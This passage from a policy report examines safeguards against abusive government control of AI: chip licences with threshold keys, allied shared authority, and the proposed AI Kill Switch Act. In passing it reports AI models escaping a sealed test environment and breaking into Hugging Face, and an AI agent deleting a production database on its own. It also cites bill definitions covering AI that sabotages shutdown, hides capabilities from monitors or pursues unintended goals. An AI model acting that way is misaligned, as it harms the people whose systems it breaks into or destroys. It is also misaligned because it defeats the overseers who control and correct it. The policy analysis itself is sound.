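| Sunset clause | Legislators who refuse to renew | Fails, unless a Senate minority can block renewal | Same |
| Vote to end an emergency | Two-thirds of both chambers | Fails | Fails |
| Vote to continue an emergency | A majority in one chamber that refuses | Fails, unless some members of the ruling party object | Same |
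| Rising majorities | A large enough minority | Works until the majority repeals the schedule | Works until repeal or until the government ignores it |
| Protected officials | The officials, and judges who enforce their protection | Fails for most regulators since *Slaughter* | Fails |
| Four-vote rule for stop orders | A board member from the minority party | Works until repeal | Fails if the board ignores the rule |
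| Narrow triggers | Outside testers and judges | Works until repeal | Fails, though testers can still publish contrary results |
| Published reasons | Officials who write them, and judges or journalists who check them | Works until repeal | Helps journalists and voters only |
| Orders that expire without a judge's approval | Judges | Works until repeal | Fails, because judges approve the orders |
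| Lawsuits by users | Users willing to sue, and judges | Works until repeal | Fails, though a lawsuit may still attract publicity |
| State consent | Governors, and judges who enforce their role | Works where the opposition governs, until repeal | States can refuse to help but cannot stop federal officers |

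## Building limits into chips and keys

Hardware looks like a good place for limits that have to outlast a change of government, because a new majority can repeal a statute within weeks but cannot rewire chips that companies have already installed. But an off-switch that a careful government builds into AI chips will also still be there when a hostile one takes office. The danger of a hardware-enabled mechanism depends on what it lets officials do and who holds the keys that control it.

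### From identifying a chip to disabling it

The table sorts the proposals by what a government could do with them. The last column gives Ansari's April 2026 readiness rating for the closest technology. On his scale, a "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| What officials can do | How it works | What a hostile government gains | Readiness |
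|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that a chip exists | The maker registers an identifier for each chip | A list of owners and sites | Near-term |
| Check a claim that the user chooses to prove | The chip signs a statement about its own work | A reason to demand more proof | Near-term for simple claims; requires R&D for whole training runs |
| Watch use without consent | The chip measures its work and reports to officials | Knowledge of what opponents are computing | Requires R&D |
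| Disable the chip | The chip stops unless officials renew its licence | A way to halt an opponent's work remotely | Requires R&D |

The danger of inheritance rises with each row. An identifier adds little to what officials can learn from building permits. A report that the chip sends automatically is more dangerous than a proof the user can decline to give, because the user cannot refuse the report and may not know about it. A government can already close a data center on its own territory by cutting the power. Remote disabling would also let it single out particular chips in a shared building, reach chips in other countries, and act without relying on officers who might refuse.

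A feature can also move from one row to another. Some proposals would have a chip shut down if it cannot confirm its location by contacting a trusted server. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that whoever runs the server could disable a chip by ignoring its messages. If chips sent their messages anonymously, the operator could not single one out, but it could still refuse to answer any anonymous messages.

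### Proving a claim without revealing the work

Signed attestation is a way to check what a chip reports about itself. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching public key. When the user asks for proof, the chip uses its secret key to sign a short statement, such as which software version it is running. Anyone with the public key can check that the statement came from this chip and that nobody has altered it. Nvidia's H100 already has a form of attestation, which lets cloud customers check a chip before trusting it with their data. Ansari considers it better suited to checking a single chip than a training run on thousands.

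Petrie and colleagues propose a much more capable version. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee" processor that can read everything entering and leaving the chip. This processor would release only a conclusion, for example that a model's training took fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing the exact figure or the method. A developer could prove that it had not secretly trained a larger model by accounting for its data center's whole capacity, job by job.

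If this worked, an inspector could enforce a limit on training without seeing a company's plans. It would be less effective against misuse, because processor activity would look the same whether a user was searching for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. Officials worried about misuse would be tempted to ask for more evidence than the chip can provide.

Another benefit, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), is that the United States would have less reason to extend export controls to more countries if owners could prove where their chips are. The paper warns that careless designs could increase government surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Its case for oversight rests partly on the view that government bodies can pursue safety more freely than companies under commercial pressure,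 but that view would not hold for a hostile government.

### Whether proof on request adds coercive power

Petrie and colleagues claim that chips built only for verification would not give states any coercive power they lack today, and that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that the user would always know what the chip was proving and could refuse an illegal demand.

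This describes the chip fairly but leaves out the pressure officials can put on its user. They could require proof as a condition of a government contract or a grid connection. Gomes favours chip-level attestation because it might let governments leave open-weight models unrestricted. But the safeguards he lists include limits on computing for "unattested workloads", so a user who declined to prove anything would get less computing power.

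According to Petrie and colleagues, a device that can check a claim can probably also block any job that fails the check. They acknowledge that whoever sets such rules could "very cheaply exert great power". Moving from the second row of the table to the fourth might then take only a software update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that designers could make the processor accept only updates that chosen stakeholders have approved. It would be safer still to give the processor no physical means of stopping the main chip, but designers would then have to move it out of the path between the chip and the network, because it could block data from there.

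### Licences that expire

A chip's owner controls the cables that lead to it, so the owner can block any order to stop. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. The chip stops working on a set date unless it has received a new licence signed with the right key. In one scheme Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip would instead slow to 1 percent of its normal performance.

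Shorter licences would let a government stop a dangerous model sooner, but would also give a developer less time to fight an abusive order. Suppose licences last 90 days and renewal dates are spread evenly. If a government stopped renewing a developer's licences, its chips would stop after 45 days on average, and the last after 90. That is far too slow to stop a model that spreads within hours, but it would give the developer almost as long as the courts took to rule against the TikTok and Xiaomi orders. One-day licences would work better in an emergency, but a hostile government could stop any developer by the next day. A breakdown at the licensing office could also shut down data centers across the country.

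Threshold authorization requires at least *k* of *n* independent holders to approve an action, so no one office can control the licences. With a threshold signature, each holder has a share of the signing key, and any *k* of them can together produce a valid signature without assembling the whole key. The principle is similar to determining a parabola, which takes three points. If five people each hold one point on a secret parabola, any three can work out the curve, but two cannot.

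Suppose a data center needs a new licence every 90 days, and three of five keyholders must sign it. The keyholders are the federal AI regulator, two state governments run by different parties, a private standards body and an allied country's regulator.

1. The operator sends all five holders a list of its chips and the new expiry date.
2. Each holder returns its part of the signature or refuses.
3. The operator combines any three parts into one signature and loads the licence onto the chips.
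4. Each chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its memory, and runs until the new date.

If a president ordered the federal regulator to refuse to sign, the other four key holders could still renew the licence. He would need three refusals, because the remaining two holders could not supply three signatures. When *k* of *n* holders must sign, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop a chip, so requiring more signatures makes a shutdown easier. If all five had to sign, one holder who obeyed the president could stop the chip.

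Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states sign the licence that keeps a chip running. All of them would have to agree to disable the chip. This is strong protection against one hostile government, but a reckless developer would need only one friendly government to keep its chips running.

Changes to the chip's rules should require a high threshold of approval, and in the paper's basic plan every approving state must sign an update. Updates would also expire, perhaps after three months, so that users could not keep old, flawed versions. But a single state could then stop every chip from working by refusing to approve the next update. To prevent this, the paper suggests letting a majority of states, or even one state, extend the existing rules. If one state could extend them alone, it could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own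 data centers.

Both papers propose a baseline as a last safeguard, and compare it to a bill of rights. A chip with an expired licence could still work in a small cluster, or run models that authorities had once approved as safe. A newspaper could keep using one of these models even if every holder refused to renew the licence. But nobody could reliably close a loophole in the baseline, or withdraw a model that later proved dangerous.

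The safeguards may also arrive later than the off-switch. Ansari puts joint cryptographic control of training runs in his lowest category, "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. He may be too pessimistic about simple licences, since firms that store cryptocurrency already use threshold signatures, and the chip only has to check one ordinary signature. Choosing who holds the key shares is harder. A government in a hurry could introduce the off-switch with a single key and promise to divide it later.

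### The Clipper chip

The United States has tried dividing a key before. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authority listen in. Each chip had its own key, split into two parts, and police needed both to decrypt a call. The government chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, to hold one part and an office in the Treasury to hold the other.

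This would have stopped a corrupt clerk in one office from selling keys. It offered little protection against a president, because both offices were in the executive branch and he could dismiss the heads of both departments. The attorney general's procedures for releasing keys created no rights for people whose calls the police intercepted. Breaking the procedures would not by itself keep the evidence out of court.

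The division also did not address other objections. The encryption method was secret, so independent experts could not examine it freely, and foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones that American officials could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption but defeat the access system by forging the data police needed to find the right key. The administration said that year that it would consider private key holders for a later system, but by then few people wanted the chip, and it had failed commercially by 1996.

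### Suspicion of Nvidia's chips in China

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, but published no technical evidence. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely shutting down chips was mature.

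Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. On August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that chips should never contain kill switches or backdoors because attackers would eventually exploit them, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He distinguished such controls from optional software features that the owner controls, such as finding a lost phone.

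Both sides had other motives. China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, while Nvidia wanted to keep selling there and to avoid new requirements at home. The regulator could still make its accusation sound plausible by citing a bill that Congress had not passed. Reber's distinction has also become less clear because, as Martin reported, Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its tracking software.

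Ball objects that on-chip controls would be a mandated security hole. This objection is strongest against processors that inspect computations for misuse and weaker against designs that provide proof on request. But the guarantee processor would also read everything passing through the chip, so a flaw in it or a stolen update key could expose that data. Ball also expects on-chip controls to push some AI work underground and give rival countries another reason to build their own chips.

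The usual answer is to publish the design and let suspicious governments examine finished chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a random sample of about one chip in 1,000 for detailed testing. If someone had altered 1,000 chips, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. With 3,000 altered chips, it would be 95 percent. Sampling is less likely to catch a government that alters only a few chips meant for one customer, so Aarne and Petrie would also assign chips to buyers at random. Both measures still depend on testers recognizing an alteration when they see it.

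### Compelling the key holders

A valid signature proves that enough key holders took part, but not that they were free to refuse. In 2013 the FBI wanted data on one user of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, and a federal court ordered the company to hand over keys that protected all its customers. The owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied them printed in tiny type on 11 pages. The court fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. He complied, then shut down the service.

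Lavabit had to surrender keys that already existed. An order to sign a new update would be closer to the FBI's demand that Apple write software to unlock an iPhone, and it is unsettled how courts would treat such an order. But a government could stop the chips by forbidding the key holders to renew the licences, so enough holders must be beyond its reach to renew them without the others. In the three-of-five example, only the allied regulator is abroad, and its signature alone would not be enough.

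Since 2010, the organization that manages the keys securing the internet's address system has required at least three of seven trusted people to unlock the signing equipment at each of its two sites. These people come from many countries, but both sites are in the United States, so an American court could order the equipment seized.

After *Slaughter* and *Bowsher*, there are also few federal offices that could serve as independent holders. The remaining candidates are mainly states, private bodies and foreign regulators, and giving any of them control over a federal licence would probably lead to a lawsuit.

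Someone must also be able to replace a lost key, or a key holder if a new government abolishes it, as Hungary abolished its data commissioner's office. A government that controls this replacement procedure can eventually choose all the key holders.

A hostile government could also order new chips without the limits. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If replacing them took as long, limits fixed in the hardware would last about five and a half to eight years, longer than one presidential term. The government could remove limits in updatable software the day it gained control of the update key.

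### Judging a proposed chip

An assessor should ask for written answers to these questions before the chip goes into production:

1. **What can the chip do now, and what could an update add?** If an update could let it report without consent or shut down, judge it by those powers.
2. **What happens to a user who refuses to prove a claim?** If refusal means losing access to computing power, the proof is compulsory.
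3. **Who signs updates?** Count how many signers one government could dismiss, forbid to sign or take to court. If they are enough to approve an update, dividing the key does not protect against that government.
4. **How many refusals stop a chip, and how soon?** Compare the time left on a licence with the time a court would need to hear a challenge.
5. **What still works after a licence expires?** Look for a baseline that covers ordinary use of approved models.
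6. **Who can inspect the design and test finished chips?** The inspectors should include people who distrust the government that requires the feature.
7. **Who can replace a key or a holder?** This should be at least as hard as changing the rules.
8. **Would a less powerful feature do?** An off-switch is hard to justify if the aim is to find smuggled chips, because a location check that cannot disable anything would serve.

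## Sharing authority among allied states

If several allied governments had to agree before anyone could cut off an AI developer, one hostile government could not do it alone. An American president can dismiss American regulators and take American companies to court, but could not dismiss a Dutch minister whose agreement was needed. The allies already have some bargaining power because no country makes advanced AI chips entirely by itself.

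### What each state could block

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates about 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. Data centers are concentrated elsewhere, with about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15 percent in China, according to 2025 figures cited by Gomes.

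| Stage | Main holder | What it could block alone | How soon users would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Sales of the leading AI chips, and of the software for designing rivals | Months; installed chips keep working |
| Lithography | Netherlands, with German mirrors and American light sources | New machines for advanced factories, and repairs to old ones | Years for new machines; months for repairs |
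| Materials and other equipment | Japan | Light-sensitive coatings and the machines that apply them | Months, once factories use up their stocks |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | Most new AI chips | Months |
| Memory | South Korea, with one large American maker | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Months |
| Data centers | United States | Computing on its own territory, including for foreign customers | Hours |

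Only the country that hosts a data center can stop a model that is already running there. The other states could limit what a developer builds next year, which is useful against a long military build-up but not in an emergency.

### American rules on foreign-made goods

Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Commerce Department requires a licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools. In May 2020 the department extended the rule to chips made for Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying Huawei within four months, although Taiwan's government had not banned the sales. In October 2022 the department applied a similar rule to AI chips for China.

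The controls on lithography look more like a joint decision. American officials lobbied against ASML's sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and in 2019 the Dutch government let the export licence lapse. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished understanding about less advanced equipment. Japan's new controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, and each government kept the right to issue its own licences.

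That October, the United States claimed authority over some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules did not cover, if they contained any American parts. The claim did not apply to countries with their own export controls on the machines, so the Netherlands regained the licensing decision when it introduced such a control in September 2024. When the United States extended its rules on chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan but not Taiwan or South Korea. The Dutch and Japanese governments had kept control over their own exports by adopting restrictions close to the American ones.

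Supply is spread across several countries, but they do not share authority. The Netherlands can refuse to export a lithography machine, but it has no vote on whether the United States lets Nvidia sell chips to China or orders Anthropic to suspend a model.

Allies have sometimes successfully resisted American export controls. In June 1982 President Reagan barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies in fulfilling the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban in November. But the Europeans could deliver the equipment from their own factories without further American help. A Dutch or Taiwanese company that defied Washington today might lose the American parts and software it needs to keep operating.

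### How a hub becomes a weapon

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why mutual dependence does not protect all countries equally. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because new members gain most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require laws and agencies that can give the hub's operator orders.

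One case is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the U.S. Treasury used subpoenas to obtain data from SWIFT's American computer center. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union forbade its companies to comply with them. SWIFT still suspended several Iranian banks that November because it needed access to the American financial system.

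A shared control regime for AI could give the countries that host its systems power over the other members. A joint registry would let its host watch the other members' data centers, and a joint licensing server would let its host cut them off. An allied agreement should settle where the records and servers are kept and which country's courts can give orders to the people who run them. Keeping copies in several member states would prevent one host from cutting off the rest, but each copy of the registry would give another government a chance to read it.

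### Proposals for joint control

Under O'Keefe's plan, named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping non-members from developing or acquiring dangerous systems. A central organization would negotiate safety standards, and each member would put them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

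O'Keefe doubts that governments would trust an international body to regulate their AI companies directly. He also admits that the plan works best if members regulate their own industries in good faith, which a hostile government would not do. Expulsion would be a strong threat to a small member but a weak one to the United States, which designs the chips and could cut off the members that voted to expel it. He expects influential members such as the United States to use intelligence and law enforcement, including abroad, to detect and correct lapses by others. That would help against a careless ally, but it would also give a hostile American government more power.

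To address unilateral action, he proposes developing today's informal coordination on export controls into a regime with procedures that restrain the stronger members. The model is COCOM, through which the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. COCOM had no treaty, but its members agreed on lists of restricted goods and in effect licensed sales jointly, since a member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country generally needed the consent of all the others. This rule did not stop a member from refusing a sale. A regime meant to prevent abuse would also need to require joint consent for restrictions, such as cutting off an ally's hospitals or newspapers from an AI model.

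Aarne and Petrie propose that several states hold the keys for approving the chips' rules, and they expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, a state could not stop the others from agreeing on a rule that slows a type of chip or model used mainly in that state. But vetoes would let the most risk-tolerant member limit how strict the rules could be, because it could refuse to sign anything stricter than it wanted.

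### Britain's access to unreleased models

The UK AI Security Institute tests new models for the British government. Developers usually give it early access under voluntary agreements. An April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes also provided for sharing model access, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

The export order against Anthropic in June locked out cyber defenders in allied countries along with everyone else abroad, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption. The technology news site TNW reported that a source close to President Trump had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one.

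Anthropic later offered its Claude Mythos 5.1 model only to American organizations. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was the first developer to withhold a major model from the British institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. On September 24 Politico reported a likely reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the U.S. government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

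The news reports mention no statute or formal order. A senior American official told Politico that the government's policy for every new frontier model was to secure its own systems before partners saw the model. The voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 also put the government ahead of other partners. But the policy did not always shut Britain out. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

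OpenAI and Anthropic could refuse the White House's request but would risk displeasing it, according to a Politico report relayed in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

Britain had no legal right to the models, so it lobbied for access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described weeks of talks with the American government and the developers, including at a gathering that King Charles hosted in Scotland. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that Washington had dropped the request. Narayan announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's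 Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

None of this shows that the American government was hostile. Testing a model at home first is reasonable when it is very good at finding software flaws, and the restriction ended within weeks of becoming public. But a hostile government could make the same request for a worse reason. If a president had arranged for a model to be secretly loyal to him, a foreign laboratory would be one of the few places he could not order to ignore that loyalty. He could keep the model from reaching the laboratory by asking the developer to wait.

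A University of Surrey press release on the June order recommends that mid-sized countries negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. That would give Britain a promise to cite, although the 2024 agreement was also between public bodies. A guarantee would be stronger if breaking it automatically had consequences. Britain could require its own institute to complete a test of a model before public agencies buy it. A developer that complied with a request from Washington to prevent the test would then lose sales, so it would have a reason to argue against the request. The EU already has similar leverage through the AI Act.

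### Five states and their votes

Suppose five allied states must use divided keys to authorize any shutdown of a developer's chips. Each has a 9.5 percent chance of a hostile government over 20 years, independent of the others. The chance that exactly *j* of them are hostile is C(5, *j*) × 0.095^*j* × 0.905^(5−*j*), where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* states out of five. For three states this is 10 × 0.000857 × 0.819, or 0.70 percent. Adding the chances for four and five gives a chance of about 0.74 percent that three or more are hostile.

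The same formula gives the chance that hostile governments can block a justified shutdown. Blocking it takes three refusals if three of the five states must approve, but only one refusal if all five must.

| Approvals needed | Hostile governments can order a shutdown | Hostile governments can block one | Can order one, with a 2% shared wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 39% | under 0.001% | 41% |
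| 2 of 5 | 7.4% | 0.04% | 9.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.04% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| 5 of 5 | under 0.001% | 39% | 2.0% |

The last column adds a 2 percent chance that one political wave, such as the reaction to a war or a depression, brings hostile governments to power in all five states. For the three-of-five rule, the total risk of an abusive shutdown is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0074, or about 2.7 percent. With that chance included, requiring five approvals instead of three reduces this risk only to 2.0 percent but raises the risk of a blocked shutdown from 2.7 to 41 percent. Choosing members whose politics do not move together would help more than requiring more approvals.

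These figures overstate the risk in one respect. The 9.5 percent is the chance that a state has a hostile government at some point in 20 years, but three governments would have to be hostile at the same time to order a shutdown together.

The calculation understates the risk in one respect, because a government that is not hostile can still vote for an abusive shutdown under pressure. If a hostile American president had an even chance of pushing two allies into signing, perhaps by threatening tariffs or their supply of chips, that alone would give a risk of 0.095 × 0.5, or 4.75 percent, more than six times the figure for three independent hostile governments. The calculation is therefore most reassuring where the members depend on one another about equally, which is not the case for the United States and its allies today.

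### Deadlock, withdrawal and control of the ground

Honest governments can block a shutdown too, because they may read the evidence differently. If each of five governments independently has an 80 percent chance of recognizing a real danger, at least three will approve a shutdown 94 percent of the time, but all five only 33 percent.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM in the 1990s, requires every member to agree to new export controls. Russia is a member, and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it blocked new controls on technology. Several other members then introduced matching controls through their own laws. An AI agreement should therefore specify what members may do when a vote fails. It could let any state order a system on its own territory to be stopped for a few days while the other members decide, with the order lapsing unless they approve it.

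Aarne and Petrie point out that a country able to make its own chips could also gradually escape shared rules by producing chips without the controls, although the other states would have time to react. Governments could divide production so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone.

The two researchers also model when leaving an agreement would benefit a bloc. Two blocs each get a value of 1 from keeping the agreement. If one leaves, it starts a race that has a probability *d* of ending in catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the bloc that left first wins with probability *v*. Winning is worth *W*, and losing is worth nothing. Staying is better as long as *W* × (1 − *d*) × *v* is less than 1. If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 percent, a bloc gains by leaving only if *v* is above 74 percent.

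The result depends heavily on how much a government values winning. If *W* is 3, a government is better off leaving once its chance of winning is above 37 percent. A ruler who expects victory to secure his own power permanently might value it that highly, so the agreement would be least reliable with the kind of government it is meant to restrain.

A hostile American government could physically close data centers on its own soil without asking the other key holders, whatever voting rule they had agreed on. Shared keys would protect users in Britain or Japan from remote shutdown much better than they would protect an American newspaper. The newspaper would be safer if it could also use a model running in an allied country, but if export controls applied to the model, the developer would need American permission to send it there.

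Owning the site does not always give a government control of the business, because another state may control the next stage of production. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Within days, China banned exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

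### Power over everyone outside the club

Sharing authority among allies would leave most of the world without a vote. According to research that Gomes cites, only 30 countries host public cloud regions with AI chips, and China and the United States together have nearly as many of these regions as all other countries combined. He argues that restricting access to models without offering an alternative makes other countries more dependent on foreign providers and pushes some users toward unaudited services.

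American advice on chip policy gives outsiders some reason for suspicion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers and using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended offering other countries useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing. Both proposals may serve American security, but they treat other countries' dependence as an advantage to preserve. Alliance membership did not guarantee good treatment either. The Diffusion Framework of January 2025 capped chip shipments to Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members.

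In reply, O'Keefe proposes sharing the benefits through subsidized access to models, computing capacity or cash, and letting the receiving countries help decide what they get. He acknowledges that many poorer countries think similar nuclear programmes fell short. Aid also does not protect a country from being cut off, since the club could withdraw the aid along with the chips.

A vote would protect outsiders better. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one seat among the key holders. But some of those states are autocracies, and O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should join. In the same five-state example, if the shared seat replaces one of the five and has a 50 percent chance of being in hostile hands, the risk of an abusive shutdown under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.7 percent to about 2.5 percent. That is still about a quarter of the risk if one allied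 government could act alone.

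## Worked example: judging the AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The sponsors' printed text is dated July 13, eight days before the disclosure, which weighs against the concern reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the breach.

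Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, bases much of his case on the June order against Anthropic. He argues that the US government had to improvise with a trade law that gave it no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure". Rozenshtein also criticized the order for lacking a coherent legal framework, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

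Several AI safety groups support the bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters wanted developers to keep a guaranteed ability to shut their systems down. Requiring that ability is the less disputed half of the bill, because a company can have an off-switch without the government having the power to order its use.

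On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, but by then his party will control the House and he will be one of its leaders. He also has some Republican support. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky backed a kill switch requirement in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

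### What the text requires

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. For the bill to apply, the company that operates the system must also offer it to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

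Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. The company would carry out any shutdown order itself, and the department would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

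The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Before issuing an order, he would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. Any one of four events would count:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
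2. The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
3. It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The secretary must consider a graduated framework when he writes the rules, but he does not have to try a milder step before ordering a shutdown. The bill is therefore weaker than the system Lieu describes, which restricts first and shuts down only when milder steps are not enough.

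These limits are still better than those on the June export letter. The bill defines the incident, requires proportionality, provides for court review and applies to few companies. Refusing an order would bring fines, not the prison sentences possible under export law.

### How much it would help an honest government

The bill might not have applied to either the Hugging Face breach or the June order, though Lieu's office presents it as an answer to both. The breach began during a structured test of a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast points out. Officials could argue that the test ended when the models reached another company's servers, but the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. In June, officials feared that a jailbreak would lead to attacks. Under the bill, they would have had to wait for a covered incident or stretch the definition to include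 the jailbreak.

The revenue test may leave another gap. If courts apply the $500 million threshold to each model separately, a developer's newest and most capable model would be outside the law for months, because a model released this spring had no revenue last year. A court might instead count all of a developer's AI revenue, and Congress could settle the question by specifying in a few words which revenue counts.

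A 15-day reporting deadline is also too long for a power officials may need within hours. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill to stop a cyber intrusion immediately. He expects companies to do just enough to meet the federal standard instead of competing on safety. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* adds that a shutdown could disrupt critical services that depend on the model. The bill partly addresses this by having the secretary consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure.

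### What a hostile secretary could do

A hostile government can already take a model offline with an export letter. The bill's added harm would come mostly from removing the need for a connection to exports, giving the secretary the backing of a statute, and letting him order companies to cut off particular users. Thierer calls such a switch an "extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Reason also mentions a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because people feared for free speech.

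The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year, and could consider any factor he finds relevant. The updates could help the law keep up with falling computing prices, but a hostile secretary could use them to lower the revenue threshold to reach a small company that serves the opposition, or write the definition to exclude an ally. He would still have to make the change by rule, which normally gives the public a chance to comment and companies a chance to sue, and he could not remove the non-commercial exemption.

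The definition of an incident gives the secretary more freedom, because only one of the four qualifying events requires a minimum amount of harm. Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April and then admitted acting on its own. A secretary could classify that as loss of control and issue an order against the model's developer, if the bill covered that developer. Developers would have to report such incidents, so the secretary would have a record of them to choose from. The bill also sets no limit on how old an incident may be.

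The account clause is the most useful to someone who wants to punish a critic. The bill requires companies to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a violation of law or the terms of service. An honest secretary could cut off one hacker and leave everyone else connected, which would be far better than the worldwide shutdown in June. But a hostile secretary could name a newspaper just by finding a risk that it would break the terms. He could also name a "use pattern" that includes everyone who asks a model to analyze leaked government documents.

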